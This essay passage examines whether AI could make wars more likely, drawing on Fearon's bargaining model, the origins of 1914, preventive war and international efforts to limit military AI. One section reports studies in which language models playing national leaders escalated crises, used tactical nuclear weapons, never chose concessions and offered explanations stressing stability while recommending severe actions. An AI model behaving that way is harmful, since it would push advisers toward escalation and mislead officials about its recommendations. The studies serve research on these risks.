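Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1. If they fought, A would win with probability *p*, and the winner would take all of it. War would also cause losses of *a* to A and *b* to B. Fighting is therefore worth *p* − *a* to A, which will refuse any smaller share. It is worth (1 − *p*) − *b* to B, which will let A have at most *p* + *b*. Because both losses are above zero, B's limit is always higher than A's minimum, and both states would do better with any division that gives A a share between those two values than with war.

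That result depends on both states using the same value of *p*. The table shows what happens when their values differ, assuming war reduces each side's payoff by 0.10.

| A's estimate of its chance of winning | B's estimate of A's chance | A demands at least | B concedes at most | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.55 | None |

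In the last row, the estimates differ by 0.25, which is more than the two sides' combined losses from war (0.20), so no division satisfies both sides, even though each is acting sensibly given what it believes.

Fearon does not think such a disagreement explains a war by itself, because the two sides could share what they know and correct their estimates. They often don't, because each has secrets and a reason to bluff. In 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japanese intelligence clearly understood Russia's weaknesses in the region, and few foreigners knew how much Japan's army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had told them its army was good, and explaining the war plan would have helped Russia defeat Japan. Russia therefore made no real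 concessions, and Japan attacked.

A technology with no combat record can widen such disagreements. Its owner keeps the trial results secret, and may not be able to prove that it works without showing the enemy how to counter it. The problem is worse for software than for most older weapons, such as tanks, because a rival can't judge the quality of a targeting program from satellite photographs.

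Analysts can also reach different conclusions from the same facts. Fearon excludes this possibility from his strict theory, which assumes perfectly rational leaders, but it fits General Benedek's confidence in the bayonet in 1866.

Better information about weapons would not prevent every war of this kind. States can agree on who would win and still misjudge how much the other side is willing to suffer. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

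### Did belief in a quick victory cause the First World War?

Political scientists often use 1914 as the main example of a war that began because leaders misunderstood their weapons. In *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984), Stephen Van Evera argued that Europeans came to believe that attackers had the advantage just as rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways were making defence stronger. He considered this belief a principal cause of the war. He drew on Jack Snyder's work on similar biases in French, German and Russian war plans.

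Some of the reasoning was very poor. Ferdinand Foch tried to prove mathematically that better firearms favoured the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. But the ratio is still two to one, and the calculation ignores that the attackers are crossing open ground while the defenders are behind cover.

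Van Evera describes several dangers that arise when leaders think attack is easy. They adopt more aggressive policies because conquest looks easy. Small changes in the balance of forces seem to matter more, so each side wants to mobilise or strike first and hides its plans. Countries also become more anxious to keep their allies, which helps local quarrels spread.

Keir Lieber (2007) disagreed about Germany in *The New History of World War I*. He used newly available evidence to argue that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe and knew it would almost certainly be long and bloody. In his account, they neither misjudged modern warfare nor attacked for fear that their enemies would move first. In *Correspondence*, Snyder and Lieber (2008) then debated what this history meant for theories of war.

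Historians now mostly agree with Lieber about how long leaders expected the war to last. In *Imagined War* (2025), David Morgan-Owen reviews the research and finds it hard to believe that leaders on any side shared an expectation of a short war. In August 1914, Britain began raising armies that would not be ready until well into 1915. Germany's chief of staff, the younger Moltke, chose not to invade the Netherlands, partly so that Germany could keep importing supplies through it if the war was long. The Conversation's *Was Europe Really Ready for World War I?* also concludes that writers have overstated the short-war belief.

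Many generals praised the offensive, as Van Evera's quotations show. But Morgan-Owen explains that German planners wanted a quick victory because they feared a long war, which their enemies would probably win with their larger populations and economies. Wanting a quick victory doesn't show that the planners expected one. Similarly, General Joffre attacked in August 1914 to hold German troops in the west while Russia advanced in the east, not to win the war at once.

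Historians agree less about why German leaders took the risk. Lieber emphasises their wish to dominate Europe, while Morgan-Owen also cites research suggesting that the military elite wanted to protect its status in German society. The present view may not last. 1914-1918-Online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* notes that every consensus so far has been fragile and short-lived.

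If historians are right that leaders in 1914 expected a terrible war and still chose it, the armies' slow progress with machine-gun doctrine helps explain why so many men died in the early attacks, but not why the war began. This suggests that a realistic view of AI may not keep leaders out of a war. A state that fears a long war may also be the most tempted by software that seems to make a quick one possible.

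### The fear of losing a temporary lead

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon's model shows how this can happen even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory, and B has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war for it this year but only a 30 per cent chance next year. If B's losses from fighting would equal 10 per cent of the territory's value, war is worth 50 per cent of that value to B now and 20 per cent next year. A could then keep B from fighting next year by leaving it only 20 per cent. A can promise today to let B keep half the territory permanently, but nobody can hold A to that promise once it is stronger. B therefore attacks now to avoid having to accept the smaller share later, even if it doesn't expect A to invade.

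Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But 1914 does not fit this pattern neatly, because if Germany was losing ground to Russia, Russia should have preferred to wait. In *Better Now Than Later*, Snyder (2014) asks why all the continental great powers saw that year as a favourable moment to fight. According to SIWPS's *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*, his explanation is that each power was influenced by worries about its allies and by its domestic politics. A government might, for example, trust its ally to fight this year but not in three years.

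No single new weapon created these fears. The powers were comparing whole armies, railway networks and alliances.

AI could create a similar fear if a government believed, rightly or wrongly, that its lead would be both decisive and brief. Horowitz expects most military AI to give its first user only a limited advantage, and if leaders agreed with him, they would have little reason to fight before a rival caught up. Two precedents are also reassuring. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its four-year monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945. It later lost its lead in missiles with several warheads much sooner than its officials expected, again without a war.

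### Systems that act before leaders can

Speed becomes dangerous when the side that moves first gains a large advantage. Suppose A has a 65 per cent chance of winning if it strikes first and a 40 per cent chance if B does. The difference of 0.25 again exceeds the combined cost of war (0.20). Even if both sides agree on every number, any peaceful division leaves at least one of them better off attacking by surprise.

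Fearon doubts that such an extreme case explains real wars. European leaders in 1914 thought it very important to strike first, but they had been at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks a first-strike advantage usually makes other problems worse by leaving less room for a deal, so in 1914 a few steps intended as warnings, such as mobilising troops, were enough to commit both sides to war.

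A military that fears a surprise attack has a reason to let machines respond, because they are faster than people. Payne (2026) summarises several warnings about this in *AI Arms and Influence*. Paul Scharre worries that algorithms will outpace human deliberation. James Johnson argues that shorter decision times and opaque software could disrupt the careful signalling that nuclear deterrence depends on. Faster analysis could also give leaders more time to think, but only if they use the time that way.

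In the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, an officer gave an order that was not meant to make a launcher fire, but it fired and hit an American aircraft. The United States could investigate that accident privately. If the aircraft had been Russian, both governments would have faced a crisis that neither intended.

No war is known to have begun this way, so the case for worrying relies on accidents and theory. Delays in developing doctrine are more relevant to this danger than to the other three, because doctrine should settle when a machine may fire and who can stop it. Past armies took 5 to 28 years after ordering a weapon to develop suitable doctrine for it, so two rivals could easily enter a crisis with AI systems that neither has learned to control.

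### What AI models did in simulated crises

AI has never been in charge during a real nuclear crisis, so researchers have asked language models to play the leaders in imaginary ones. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested five models that are now several generations old. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a simulation, in which models ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions ranging from negotiating to starting a war. The conflicts escalated at first with every model, even from a neutral starting point. The models tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

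Payne, of King's College London, ran a more elaborate test in 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced its own intended move. It then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a choice with a more violent one, and only the side whose choice was replaced was told.

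The table shows the share of games in which each model reached or passed each step. A model's game against a copy of itself counts twice, so each model has 14 results.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

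GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule escalated its chosen action, which was a large nuclear campaign in one case and a final nuclear warning in the other. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

GPT-5.2 changed the most when it faced a deadline. Without one, it seldom used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models, but when it had a deadline it used them in every game and won three-quarters of its games against the others. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, because no scenario was run both with and without a deadline.

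None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side give way. But some of this aggression may come from the design of the games. Payne's instructions gave one of the countries a leader who liked taking risks, and every game had a winner.

The models' behaviour is hard to judge without knowing what people would do. In an earlier study that Payne describes, Lamparth and colleagues found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), Solopova, Skorik and colleagues compared six models with groups of students at American universities. They gave the models the same briefings and options that the students had used in exercises about the Middle East, Taiwan, the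 Arctic and an American wildfire.

In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to 16 to 33 per cent. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students about 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Part of the fall occurred because the wildfire exercise, which produced the most agreement, had only one round.

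The students and all the models chose harsher actions as the exercises went on, so escalation is not unique to machines. But the models' explanations emphasised stability and cooperation, and an official who read only the explanation could miss how severe the recommended action was.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model was advising and put every question to each model five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but chose to threaten their use 8 to 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

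A model also gave the same answer in all five attempts for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31 per cent of their answers when advising North Korea, but in 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences between the countries' policies, so it does not prove that the models are biased.

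### What a simulation can show about a real crisis

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games but chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its benchmark answers on escalation. Some of this gap arises because the first figure counts whole games and the second counts single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon each turn would use one at least once in 28 per cent of 16-turn games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up, since Payne's models competed to win over many turns and had several kinds of limited nuclear strike to choose from, while the benchmark asked for a single recommendation.

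We can't use any of these percentages to estimate how likely nuclear war would be if governments used AI, because they depend too much on the rules of the game. The people in Solopova and colleagues' study were students, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. A military would also give a model its own instructions, documents and tools, which could change how the model behaves.

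Simulations are better at showing which changes affect the outcome, because researchers can rerun a crisis with one change, which is impossible in real life. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), for example, compares games in which the players can communicate, there are more than two players, or the players know when the game will end. The study's purpose is to connect each change in the rules to a theory about why conflicts escalate, and it does not claim that models behave like real leaders.

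The unstable answers are the most useful warning for a military that already uses language models as advisers. An officer who asks a question once cannot know that the same model might have answered differently a minute later, and automation bias could make the officer accept the answer too readily. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question and shuffling the options when testing models. A headquarters could do the same before relying on a model.

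### Reasons to expect less escalation

Leaders may be more careful with a weapon because they don't yet understand it. Fearon's model gives one reason. Suppose two possible wars would each leave a country with half the disputed territory on average, but the first would leave it with between 40 and 60 per cent and the second with everything or nothing. A leader who cares most about survival would be less willing to fight the second war. If an untested technology makes extreme results more likely, it could therefore discourage both sides from fighting.

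Individual commanders can be cautious too, like the American warship captain who put off an AI update in 2024. But caution is hard to study, because a crisis that ends quietly attracts less attention than a war. And the leaders of 1914 went to war despite serious doubts about how it would go.

Uncrewed weapons may also make some incidents less dangerous, because a government can lose a machine without having to avenge a crew. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes in response and then called them off, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Holding back might have been harder if Iran had killed a pilot.

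But in Fearon's model, drones could also make war more likely. If they halved the cost of war to 0.05 for each side, a deal would be ruled out once the two sides disagreed about the odds by more than 0.10, rather than 0.20. Drones are also a weak way to show determination. A warning is most convincing when a less determined state would not risk sending it, and almost any state can risk a cheap drone. Uncrewed systems could therefore lead to more clashes, each less likely to escalate. One incident in 2019 isn't enough to tell whether the overall risk would rise or fall.

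A broader reason for doubt is that new weapons seldom cause quarrels, though they can make existing ones harder to settle. None of the wars discussed here began because one side had a new weapon. Prussia had its needle guns by 1859 but did not fight Austria until 1866. Russia and Japan fought over Korea and Manchuria. Armies bought machine guns and aeroplanes for years before 1914 without going to war over them.

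### Attempts to limit the risk

Governments have tried to agree on common rules for military AI at international summits, but support fell at the third. More than 50 countries endorsed the document from the 2023 summit in The Hague, and more than 60 endorsed the one from Seoul in 2024. The third summit was held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Three weeks later, RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 endorsements of the summit's final document. Neither the United States nor China had endorsed it, although at least one of the two had endorsed each earlier document.

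The declaration contains 20 principles. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, countries affirm that people are responsible for AI-powered weapons and commit to risk assessments, thorough testing and training for users. They also agree to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security". That exception lets a state withhold the details a worried rival would most want to know.

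RSIS is unsure whether there will be another summit, and thinks any future one should aim to produce more than a document. Countries also have a more formal forum at the United Nations. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* describes a General Assembly process that includes more states and has its first informal meeting planned for June 2026 in Geneva.

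Countries have agreed more widely about nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use them. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

These commitments address the danger of a machine launching a nuclear weapon by itself. They don't stop software from influencing the warnings and options that reach a president, who might have only minutes to decide. Outsiders also can't easily check whether states keep them, and a state might see an advantage in breaking them. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that an automated nuclear threat may be more believable because it leaves people less able to back down.

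A promise of human control would also not reduce the fear of losing a temporary lead, because people can deliberately start a preventive war. Fearon suggests that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting its new strength or giving some of it away, as European powers once did by compensating one another with territory. A country could in theory share AI models or accept a limit on its computing power for the same reason. But its rivals would have to be able to verify the limit and believe that it would last.
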